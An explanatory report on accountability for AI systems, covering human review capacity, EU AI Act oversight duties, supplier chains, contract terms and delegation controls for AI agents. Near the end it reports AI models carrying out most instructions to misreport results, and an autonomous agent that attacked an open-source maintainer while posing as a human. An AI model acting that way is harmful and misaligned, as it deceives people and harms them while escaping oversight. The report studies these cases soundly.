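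Every number in that sum comes from somebody other than the reviewers:

| Choice | Who makes it | Minutes per reviewed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers check all 120,000 decisions | Costa, within her budget | 4.95 |
| The lender pays for twelve reviewers | Finance director | 9.9 |
| Reviewers check only refusals, a third of the total | Costa | 14.9 |
| Applications grow to 600,000, with six reviewers | Board | 0.99 |
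| Applications grow to 600,000, and reviewers check only refusals | Board and Costa | 3.0 |

Checking only refusals gives reviewers more time for each decision they check, but nobody looks at the loans the model wrongly approves. The lender would need 30 reviewers to keep roughly five minutes per decision after the growth.

Whether five minutes is enough depends on the work. If comparing an application with its payslips, tax return and credit file takes twelve minutes, six reviewers can properly review about 41% of the 120,000 decisions. They could skip the rest or check all of them badly. A reviewer who has to make that choice alone is making a policy decision that belongs to a manager.

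The choice of system also affects the workload, and a buyer who compares only accuracy can miss the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, the lender would have to review 11,520 more cases a year with the first system than with the second, which would occupy 1.4 reviewers at twelve minutes per case.

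In the best-known allegation of hurried review, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a system called PXDX to deny claims in batches. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* repeats the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna disputes this portrayal, saying that the tool is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it matches codes to pay doctors faster, and that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. If the reported average is right, a doctor's name on a denial would be very weak evidence that the doctor had considered the claim. The lender's reviewers would have about 250 times as long, which might still be too little.

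A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer of a model that is right 99% of the time would also approve 99% of its outputs. Managers sometimes use the rate as a test anyway. An AI adoption executive quoted by ITPro suspects a rubber stamp if people approve 99% of what the AI proposes. A lender would learn more by adding applications with known errors to the review queue. If the reviewers caught 12 out of 40, the lender could estimate that review stops about 30% of such errors and decide whether to keep paying for it.

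*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one more control whose timing and effectiveness need to be evaluated directly, because workload, missing information and badly placed approval steps can all weaken it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Two provisions of the EU AI Act deal with the people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

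- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar

For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

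Article 26(2), the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers with authority, adds that these people must also have "the necessary support".

The list in Article 14 is sensible, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. The list also omits time. A reviewer with 59 seconds per case arguably lacks "the necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time, and a deployer could decide that its overseers have enough support without ever measuring how many errors they catch. Green proposed a stricter rule, under which agencies would have to show evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and publish that evidence for democratic approval. A private lender has no electorate to consult, but its board could ask for the same evidence.

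The Act also doesn't require one person to do all the overseeing. A lender in the EU could let underwriters reverse individual outputs and give a director like Costa the power to interrupt the system. It would be a mistake to assign oversight to the underwriters alone without giving them that power.

### Judgements the reviewer inherits

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may have had no part in the most important judgement. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, gives the example of a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist from an AI system that the firm trained on past hiring records to predict who would be a "high performer". The recruiter can override the ranking, and the firm can later name her as the person responsible. But she never examined what "high performer" meant in those records, so what makes a good candidate was decided before she saw the list.

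Walton distinguishes an attributive gap, where an outcome can't be traced to anybody, from an answerability gap, where it can be traced to someone who never exercised judgement over the terms of the decision. Naming the recruiter closes only the attributive gap. He adds that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because a good track record makes it reasonable to stop checking. His paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and he runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, though his argument is philosophical and doesn't depend on his data.

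An obvious objection is that employees have always applied standards they didn't write and are still expected to answer for their decisions. An underwriter in 1990 followed the bank's lending policy, and a judge applies statutes passed by others. Walton accepts that older statistical models could also carry unexamined standards, but thinks fluent, finished-looking output makes those standards harder to notice.

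The objection shows that a reviewer needn't have written the standard they apply. But somebody wrote the lending policy, and an underwriter in 1990 could read it and complain that it was unfair to people returning from parental leave. A model may have learned from old loan records to penalise gaps in employment, without anybody deciding that it should. It seems fair to hold a reviewer to inherited standards if the reviewer can see them and somebody else answers for them.

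Walton lists five points at which people tend to skip their own judgement. Applied to the lender, they fall to different people:

| Point | Question at the lender | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Should the model only avoid defaults, or also reach people whom other lenders turn away? | Costa, within the board's strategy |
| Standards | Is 610 the right cut-off, and how many wrong refusals are tolerable? | Costa |
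| Verification | What does a reviewer check, with which documents and for how long? | Owen Price, head of underwriting |
| Acceptance | Should this refusal stand? | The underwriter |
| Final form | Does the letter give the real reason and a way to challenge it? | Costa |

### What a reviewer can answer for

The underwriter answers for a narrow set of failures. Suppose the model reads a self-employed applicant's income as zero, and underwriter 17 confirms the refusal. If the underwriter had twelve minutes and the tax return open beside the model's figure but didn't look at the return, they should answer for that. If they had 59 seconds and a screen that showed only the score, Price is responsible because he designed the review, unless he had asked for more time or better screens and Costa or the finance director had refused.

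Real cases will fall between these two. A forum can then ask whether another competent underwriter, with the same screen, workload and training, would have caught the error. Planted errors also help answer this. If five of the six reviewers miss the same planted error, disciplining those five won't fix anything, and Price has to explain the design. It is fair to question a reviewer who regularly misses planted errors that the other five catch.

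Whatever their workload, reviewers also shouldn't record a check they didn't make or confirm a refusal they know is wrong. They should tell someone when they can't keep up or when the same odd result keeps appearing, since they may see a pattern days before it reaches a monthly report. An underwriter who noticed ten incomes of zero in a morning and said nothing would have to account for not reporting them. Price would have to account for that silence if the underwriters had nobody to tell, or if the last one who spoke up had been marked down for slowing the queue.

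## Accountability across suppliers

Owen Price can redesign the underwriters' screens because he and the underwriters work for the same lender. Neither he nor Maria Costa can give orders to the engineers who built the lending model, because those engineers work for the supplier. The supplier may also buy parts of the system from other companies. An accountability chain that spans several companies depends on contracts and on what each company tells the next.

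### Four companies behind one refusal

Suppose the supplier is a software vendor that wrote the scoring part of the lending model itself but uses another company's language model to read payslips and tax returns. The system runs on rented computers. A single refusal then involves four companies:

| Company | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The language model's training, updates and withdrawal | The vendor's requests, if the contract lets it look | Whether a figure the model read led to a refusal |
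| Cloud host | The computers, storage and network | Traffic, failures and logins | What a decision means for an applicant |
| Software vendor | The scoring model and the document-reading instructions | Its own tests and error reports | How the provider trained the language model |
| Lender | The cut-off score, the purpose and whether to use the model at all | Applications, refusals and complaints | Changes by the other companies, until the results shift |

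The fault with self-employed incomes could have arisen between these companies. Suppose the provider updates its language model, which then leaves the income field blank when a tax return shows no monthly salary. The vendor's software turns the blank into zero, and the lender's cut-off excludes anyone with no income. None of the companies can see all three steps, and each can defend its own. The provider can say that a blank is better than a guess, the vendor that its software has always treated blanks as zero, and the lender that it shouldn't lend to people with no income.

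In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an algorithmic supply chain as a set of organisations, linked by flows of data, that produce an outcome together. Each organisation has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it can't see who else is involved or what they are doing. The lender knows its vendor but perhaps not which language model the vendor uses, and the model provider may never have heard of the lender. The vendor could also switch providers overnight, making the lender's map of its suppliers out of date.

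Language models add a further obstacle because they usually work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can't see anyone else's. The provider might instruct the model to keep answers short, while the vendor instructs it to list every source of income. The lender would see an incomplete list of incomes but neither of the conflicting instructions.

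*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know that it has created one, or may have made a component that becomes risky only when combined with someone else's. A contract can help with confidentiality, but it can't make a supplier disclose something it doesn't know. Somebody has to test the complete system to find faults like the blank income field. In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings together regulators and industry, also stressed testing the whole system as well as its parts, because suppliers can update models independently (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

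*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds still relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains.

### What UK financial firms know about the systems they buy

The 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey provides some figures for UK financial firms. The figures here come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), and from Lewis Silkin and Legal 500. The detailed findings are generally based on the survey's 105 full responses.

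| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties supplied the system | 39% | All the AI systems that firms reported |
| Third parties supplied the system | 53% | Reported systems that firms rated highly material |
| The firm relied on deep technical understanding | 77% | Firms, for systems they developed themselves |
| The firm relied on deep technical understanding | 24% | Firms, for third-party systems |
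| The firm relied on vendor assurance and contracts | 81% | Firms, for highly material third-party systems |

The 39% and 53% are shares of systems, whereas the other figures are shares of firms. A bank with 200 systems therefore counts 200 times in the 39% but once in the 24%, so the 24% does not mean that firms lack a deep understanding of 76% of the systems they buy.

The 53% is also weak evidence about a typical firm, because ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly material systems, according to Lewis Silkin. Third parties could have supplied from 24% to 85% of the highly material systems at those ten, depending on how many they supplied at the other firms.

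In 2024 the third-party share was 33% for all systems and 35% for highly material ones, so reliance on suppliers seems to be growing fastest among highly material systems. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys.

Relying on a vendor's assurance can be reasonable, since Costa can't inspect every component and the vendor probably knows its own product better than she does. But an assurance is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, as TSB learned from its supplier's letter. Many firms struggle to get or use that evidence. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management to vendors' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties supplied or strongly influenced.

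Changing supplier may be difficult. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the provider relationships firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to models for 54%. Only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a provider. A lender that can't manage without its supplier will hesitate to suspend the supplier's system, even if the contract allows it.

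The Treasury has designated four cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties whose services the financial system depends on, so regulators can question them directly about resilience. That would help Costa if an outage stopped the lending model, but not if the model kept running and wrongly refused applicants. The lender is still responsible for checking its suppliers.

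### When a company tries to pass responsibility along

Courts and regulators usually ask which company must pay or change its conduct, not which person decided to use the system. A company can therefore lose a case without anyone inside it answering for what happened.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. A passenger booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying the ticket. Elsewhere on its website, the airline stated that it didn't give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim.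 It found the airline negligent and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American courts will reach the same result. The tribunal didn't need to find out who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot or who could have corrected it. The airline could have paid and left the wrong answer online.

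Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed or provides it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. It may also break the law by failing to check that its supplier trained the agent to comply. The CMA published this guidance in March and updated it on 30 October. Legal 500's summary of the update confirms that using a supplier doesn't transfer responsibility.

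Comparing an AI agent to an employee works for liability but less well for accountability. If a call centre worker gives wrong advice, a manager can ask the worker why and change what the worker does next. An AI agent can't answer to anyone, so a business needs to decide in advance which manager will explain the agent's mistakes.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday, which was not the employer, supplied software for screening job applicants that discriminated by race, age and disability. Seyfarth reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an "agent" of the employers. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not the software. According to Akin's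 *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

The case has since moved slowly:

- In May 2025 the court gave preliminary certification to the age claims, which allows other applicants to join them but doesn't establish that Workday discriminated.
- On 6 March 2026 it ruled on another of Workday's motions to dismiss parts of the case. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, read the order and concluded that it changed little.
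- The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint on 27 March, and the court later refused most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of it. According to Duane Morris, that ruling was mainly about procedure, such as whether the claims had enough connection to California.

As of July 2026, the courts had not decided whether Workday, the vendor, was liable (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). If Mobley wins, vendors will have more reason to test their products for discrimination. But holding Workday liable as an agent wouldn't by itself release the employers from liability, and it wouldn't identify who at Workday or the employers chose the screening criteria.

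The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, even if nobody was careless. Makers of defective components can also be liable, as can a company that substantially modifies a product. A manufacturer may also have to pay for defects that its later updates introduce.

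The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A patient who is injured because an AI summary left out an allergy might have a claim against the software's manufacturer. An applicant who is wrongly refused a £9,000 loan would not have one, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so manufacturers have a good reason to keep records. But because the patient doesn't have to prove fault, the case could end without anyone asking who released the faulty version.

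*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is a sensible way to divide the cost of compensation. But the lender would still need a person at the vendor who can explain why the income field went blank, and the vendor would need one at the model provider.

### Contract terms that keep the chain whole

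The lender can't appoint the vendor's staff, but its contract can give Costa someone to call and something to act on. These five terms would help her most:

| Term | A usable version | What it would change after the income fault |
|---|---|---|
| A named counterpart with authority | Ines Duarte, the vendor's head of operations, or her named deputy can restore the previous version at any hour. | Costa can reach someone who doesn't need a colleague's permission. |
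| Notice of model changes | The vendor gives ten working days' notice of any change, including changes to the language model, and provides a test copy. | The lender can try the new version on past self-employed applicants first. |
| Access to records | The vendor supplies the version, instructions and readings behind any decision within two working days, and keeps them for six years. | An investigator can see where a blank became a zero. |
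| Incident deadlines | The vendor reports a suspected fault within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause. | Costa can stop the model before complaints arrive. |
| A right to suspend use | The lender can stop using the model at once, without the vendor's agreement or a penalty. | Costa doesn't have to weigh the applicants' interests against a fee. |

Firms already negotiate over some of this. Lewis Silkin's list of prominent contract issues in the 2026 survey includes audit rights, model updates, incident management and liability. It omits a named counterpart, which is probably easier to provide than any of those four. A vendor concerned about staff turnover can name a role and keep the current holder's name and telephone number up to date.

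The vendor needs matching terms with its own suppliers. Suppose the model provider has 72 hours to report a fault to the vendor, and the vendor has another 72 hours to tell the lender. Both could meet their deadlines and the lender might still not hear about the fault until six days after the provider noticed it. At 40 people a day, the model would have wrongly assessed about 240 applicants in those six days. Notice periods also shrink. If the provider gives the vendor 14 days' notice and the vendor spends ten of them testing, the lender gets four.

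According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the AI Consortium said in February 2026 that firms may have limited control over vendors' changes, which often arrive at short notice. However, a fixed notice period would be harmful if it delayed an urgent security repair, so the contract could let the vendor make such repairs immediately, provided that Duarte tells Costa the same day and can reverse them.

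The lender can usually stop using the model by not sending it applications, but without a right to suspend, this could be expensive if the contract charges £40,000 a month regardless of use or requires a minimum number of decisions. The lender should also be able to switch the model off from its own side, because a contractual right is of little use outside working hours if only the vendor's engineers know how to do it.

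Duarte answers to her own employer, and none of these terms makes her answer to the lender's board risk committee. The lender's main sanctions are to withhold fees, claim damages or leave. Costa still has to explain why she chose this vendor and what she did with the information it gave her.

At the Bank of England's 2025 roundtables, banks and insurers said that AI providers varied in how familiar they were with financial firms' compliance requirements, which slowed negotiations over contract terms. Several participants suggested that the Bank could bring the two sides together to agree minimum standards. Standard terms would probably help small firms most, because they can rarely negotiate their own.

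### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. This resembles the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

Such a clause mainly determines what the two companies can claim from each other. If the vendor's contract with the lender contained one, the lender might have to compensate refused applicants without recovering any of the money from the vendor. But the applicants never signed that contract, so it can't by itself remove any rights they have against either company. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

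Part of the clause is defensible. A provider that sells the same model to thousands of businesses can't know which of them will use it to summarise meetings and which will use it to refuse loans. It is fair for the customer to answer for that choice, but much less fair for the customer to answer alone for a change the provider made without telling anyone.

The word "solely" also gives the customer no new information or power. Costa could sign the clause and still be unable to see the system prompt, delay an update or restore an earlier version. Under Davies's principle, she can answer for deciding to use the model on those terms, but not for the provider's engineering, which she can't change. She should therefore record, before signing, what the provider declined to tell her and why she is going ahead.

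### What a small deployer can still do

A large bank may get some of these terms, but most small organisations have to accept a standard contract or go without. Suppose a housing advice charity with six staff wants to use a general AI assistant, at £20 a month per person, to summarise the letters its clients bring in from landlords and courts. The provider won't negotiate with a customer that pays £1,440 a year.

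The charity can at least name the person who accepts what it doesn't know. Its director, Ruth Bell, might sign this record:

> I have approved the AI assistant for summarising clients' letters until 30 June. We do not know when the provider will change the model, what other instructions the assistant follows or how well it reads letters in Somali. An adviser must read every deadline in the original letter. No one may use the assistant to decide whether a client should appeal. I can stop its use at any time, and I will explain this decision to the trustees.

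Bell can't answer for how the provider trained the model, but she can explain why she thought these unknowns were acceptable for this purpose. She answers to the trustees. If an adviser misses a court date because the summary left it out, the trustees can ask whether Bell gave advisers enough time to read the originals.

Limiting the use protects clients more than the signature does. A poor summary wastes a few minutes of an adviser's time if the adviser also reads the letter, but a client could lose their home over the same error if nobody reads it.

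The charity can also check for changes the provider doesn't announce by running ten invented letters with known deadlines through the assistant every Monday. If an update made the assistant miss one deadline in five, each test would show at least one miss about 89% of the time. That falls to about 18% if it missed one in fifty, so the advisers would still need to read the originals.

Sometimes the charity should decline the system. If it wanted the assistant to decide which callers needed an emergency appointment, a wrong answer could leave someone homeless that night before anyone noticed the mistake. Without a way to catch such errors or evidence that they are rare, Bell would have no good explanation to give the trustees. If the charity declined, staff would have to sort the calls themselves and some clients would wait longer. Bell should record that decision as well, and reconsider it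 if the provider offers better evidence or the charity finds a way to check the answers in time.

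## AI agents that act on someone's behalf

When an adviser at Ruth Bell's charity uses the AI assistant to summarise a letter, the adviser reads the summary before anything happens to the client. An AI agent can act before anyone checks its work. Suppose the charity uses one to book hotel rooms for families with nowhere to sleep, and on a Friday afternoon Bell tells it to find rooms for 12 families for a week. The agent checks 60 hotels for each family and each night, a total of 5,040 searches, then writes to hotels, books rooms and pays for them. If Bell spent ten seconds approving each search, approving the searches alone would take her 14 hours.

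The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can only look up rooms has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may check the results later. It says continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", and recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions.

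Bell can't approve every search, so she has to make her main decision before the agent starts. She can decide how much it may spend, at which hotels and until when. If it books a family into a dangerous hotel, the trustees should start by asking her about those limits.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that organisations rarely say who is accountable when one agent hands a task and its permissions to another. They also report that machine identities, which include agents as well as ordinary automated accounts, outnumber human ones in company systems by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 500 staff would have more than 40,000 machine identities, too many for an investigator to find the owner of one by asking around.

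### Delegation as a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by lines. In a delegation graph, the points are people, organisations and agents, and the arrows between them show who acts for whom and who gave which permissions. The charity's graph looks like this:

```
Housing charity (principal)
   |
   v
Ruth Bell, director (grants the permissions)
   |
   |  £7,000 in total, £120 per room per night,
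   |  60 listed hotels, until next Friday at 17:00
   v
Coordinating agent
   |
   |--> Search agent: may look up rooms, may not spend
   |--> North agent: may spend up to £5,000 north of the river
   |--> South agent: may spend up to £5,000 south of the river
```

The charity is the principal, because the agents act for it and spend its money. Bell granted the permissions. Every action should lead back along the arrows to both. If a path led only to the charity, a hotel would know whom to bill, but the trustees wouldn't know whose decision to question. When someone uses an agent to book their own holiday, they are both the principal and the person who grants the permissions.

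A path counts only if three things were true when the agent acted:

- Every grant on the path was in force.
- Whoever made each grant held the permissions they passed on.
- The action fell within every grant.

If S₁ is everything Bell allowed the coordinating agent to do, S₂ is what that agent allowed the next one to do, and so on, then the last two conditions amount to this:

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ, and the action is in Sₙ

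The symbol ⊇ means "contains". Because each grant contains the next, the last agent may do only what Bell allowed the first one to do. This is enough for a list of hotels, but a shared budget needs a further check.

Several people can use the same agent. If an adviser, Tom Reid, also uses the search agent, its log has to record who each search was for. Otherwise, if the agent sent a client's name to a hotel by mistake, an investigator wouldn't know whether to question Bell or Reid.

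The graph also has to show who decided to grant the agent's permissions, which may not be the person who set up its account. At the lender, an IT administrator might create an agent's account on Maria Costa's instructions. A graph built from account records would lead to the administrator instead of Costa, so the lender would need to record that Costa granted the permissions.

### How an agent proves what it may do

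A hotel can't see the charity's graph, so the agent needs some proof of its permissions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a method that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used protocols that already let people do things like give a calendar app access to their airline bookings. For the charity, the process would work like this:

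1. Bell logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small digital file) confirming who she is.
2. She registers the coordinating agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities and limits.
3. Bell signs a delegation token. It refers to the two other tokens, for example by their fingerprints, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a hotel can check whether Bell has withdrawn it.
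4. The agent presents the tokens to a hotel's booking service, which checks the signatures and limits before accepting a booking.

The coordinating agent can then make narrower grants to the agents it uses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it received. An agent with permission only for hotels north of the river couldn't give another agent permission for the whole city. But the survey notes that an AI model may choose the scope of a grant. If a model had misread Bell's wishes and included 20 unsuitable hotels in the first grant, the cryptography would enforce that mistaken scope on every agent further down.

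Describing an agent's limits can matter as much as describing its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything in the record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent's credentials had stated that it could only read text, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

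Bell will probably want to give instructions in ordinary language, such as "only use decent hotels". South and colleagues consider such instructions too imprecise to enforce on their own. They suggest that a language model turn them into exact rules, such as a list of permitted hotels, which Bell would correct and approve. Ordinary software would then enforce the rules, so the agent couldn't book elsewhere even if someone tricked it. They present this as a design and don't settle how reliably a model would translate the instructions.

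### A £7,000 budget

By Thursday, the north agent has spent £3,900 and the south agent £2,920, which leaves £180 of Bell's £7,000. Both agents then try to book a room at the same moment, the north agent for £110 and the south agent for £95.

| Check | North agent, £110 | South agent, £95 |
|---|---|---|
| Within £120 per room per night? | Yes | Yes |
| Within the agent's own £5,000? | Yes, £4,010 | Yes, £3,015 |
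| Within the £180 left, if the other booking isn't counted yet? | Yes | Yes |
| Within the £7,000 if both go ahead? | No, the total is £7,025 | No, the total is £7,025 |

Each agent's grant is narrower than the coordinating agent's, as the rule requires, but the two £5,000 limits add up to £10,000. The charity overspent by only £25 here. If 20 agents had each seen £180 left and booked a £110 room, it would have overspent by £2,020.

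*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this by reserving money before an agent can act. The north agent's request would reserve £110, leaving £70, and the protocol would reject the south agent's request for £95. Each approval works only once, so an agent can't use it for a second room. The protocol checks an agent's authority against the same record an organisation keeps for its human staff. If that record is dated, an investigator can also use it to find out who held the authority to spend the charity's money on that Thursday.

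The coordinating agent could avoid the problem more simply by giving the north agent £4,000 and the south agent £3,000. But then the north agent might run out of money while the south agent still had hundreds of pounds it didn't need. Whichever method the charity uses, a refusal could leave a family without a room that night, so someone who can raise the limit has to be on call.

A limit also doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction. If Bell authorised a family room at £110 and the hotel substituted a single room at the same price, the authorisation wouldn't match the booking.

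Bell's grant expires on Friday at 17:00, but she might want to end it sooner. If hotels check only the expiry date, the agents can keep booking after she withdraws her permission. To prevent this, the hotels have to check for a withdrawal at every booking, or the tokens have to last only a few minutes and renew automatically until she stops the renewals. Even then, withdrawing permission doesn't cancel rooms that the agents have already booked.

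*Rethinking Access Control* describes VERA, a system that handles withdrawal of permission when people share agents. If Bell removed the only arrow from her side to the search agent, the agent would keep working for Reid because a valid path from him would remain. That is convenient if Bell has simply finished with the agent, but if she stopped using it because it was sending clients' names to hotels, it would keep sending them when working for Reid. The charity therefore needs someone who can stop the shared agent itself, as well as people who can withdraw their own grants.

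### What a valid grant leaves open

A signed grant proves that Bell's credentials authorised the agent, but it can't show whether she was right to authorise it. One of the 60 hotels might have had three police visits that month, or a £120 limit might leave only hotels an hour from the children's schools. In either case, the agents would have stayed within their permissions and every signature would be valid.

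A series of reasonable actions can also produce an unreasonable result. The agent might save a few pounds a night by moving families between hotels, and one family could end up in seven hotels in seven nights. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of authorised steps can lead to something that nobody approved. Some systems keep a history of the agent's actions and can reject prohibited combinations. Bell could use one to limit families to one move a week, but only if somebody thought of the problem.

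Asking Bell to confirm every booking might not help. If the agent books each night separately, seven nights for twelve families would require 84 confirmations, and by the sixtieth she may be clicking "approve" without reading. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue. They recommend fixed rules for common cases and a request for approval when an action is unusual or sensitive.

Bell can still explain why she chose those hotels, that budget and those checks. She should also explain how soon she noticed the families moving and what she did about it. But if the agent did something she neither asked for nor had reason to expect, the grant doesn't settle whether she deserves blame or who should pay for the harm.

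### How delegating to machines affects honesty

The person who gave the instructions may be less surprised by some harmful conduct. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so a report of ten sixes earned 60 cents whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it. The second experiment, with 801 participants, let people in the machine groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

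The results were very similar in both experiments:

| How the participant reported the rolls | How they could cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported them personally | Enter a higher number | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | Tell it to report a six when the die shows a two | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | Choose examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
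| Set a goal for the machine | Turn a dial from accuracy towards profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected people to be less honest when they could avoid spelling out the lie, but were surprised that honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write explicit rules.

The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Confusion or indifference could therefore produce a figure similar to the 15% observed. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The experiments are good evidence that vague goals make cheating easier, though perhaps not that 85% of people deliberately chose to cheat.

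People now usually instruct AI agents in words, so later experiments that used written instructions are closer to Bell's situation. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the same die task, about a quarter of the instructions were, by the participants' own account, requests for at least some cheating. Participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than people. A second task involved reporting income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants told machines to declare slightly less of the income than they told people to declare, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

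Human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance the most. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about the people giving the instructions don't depend on the models' age, but they come from online tasks with small payments.

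This gives the charity a reason to keep the exact instructions along with the grant. If Bell wrote "get the lowest price you can", the agent might tell a hotel that a family qualified for a discount when it didn't. A human booking clerk might have refused to lie or asked her first. The trustees should ask Bell what she expected the agent to do and why she didn't forbid false claims. Without the instructions, she could say that the agent had invented the lie, and nobody could judge how much her wording had encouraged it.

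### Finding someone to question after an incident

An unidentified operator had delegated work to the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent had a human-looking identity on a code-sharing site, a blog and the social network X. OpenClaw's default settings encouraged such identities, so the operator may not have planned a disguise. The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. An agent's apology doesn't make anyone answer for letting it publish under that identity.

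The open-source community became the forum by default. It could discuss the attack and criticise the agent, but for over a week it couldn't summon or penalise the operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. These comments appeared mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog, where readers saw its version of events first.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability in this case. That is probably more than they would find in most systems, because they chose what they describe as the most autonomous publicly documented agent. They relied on three public sources, so they can't rule out the other three conditions.

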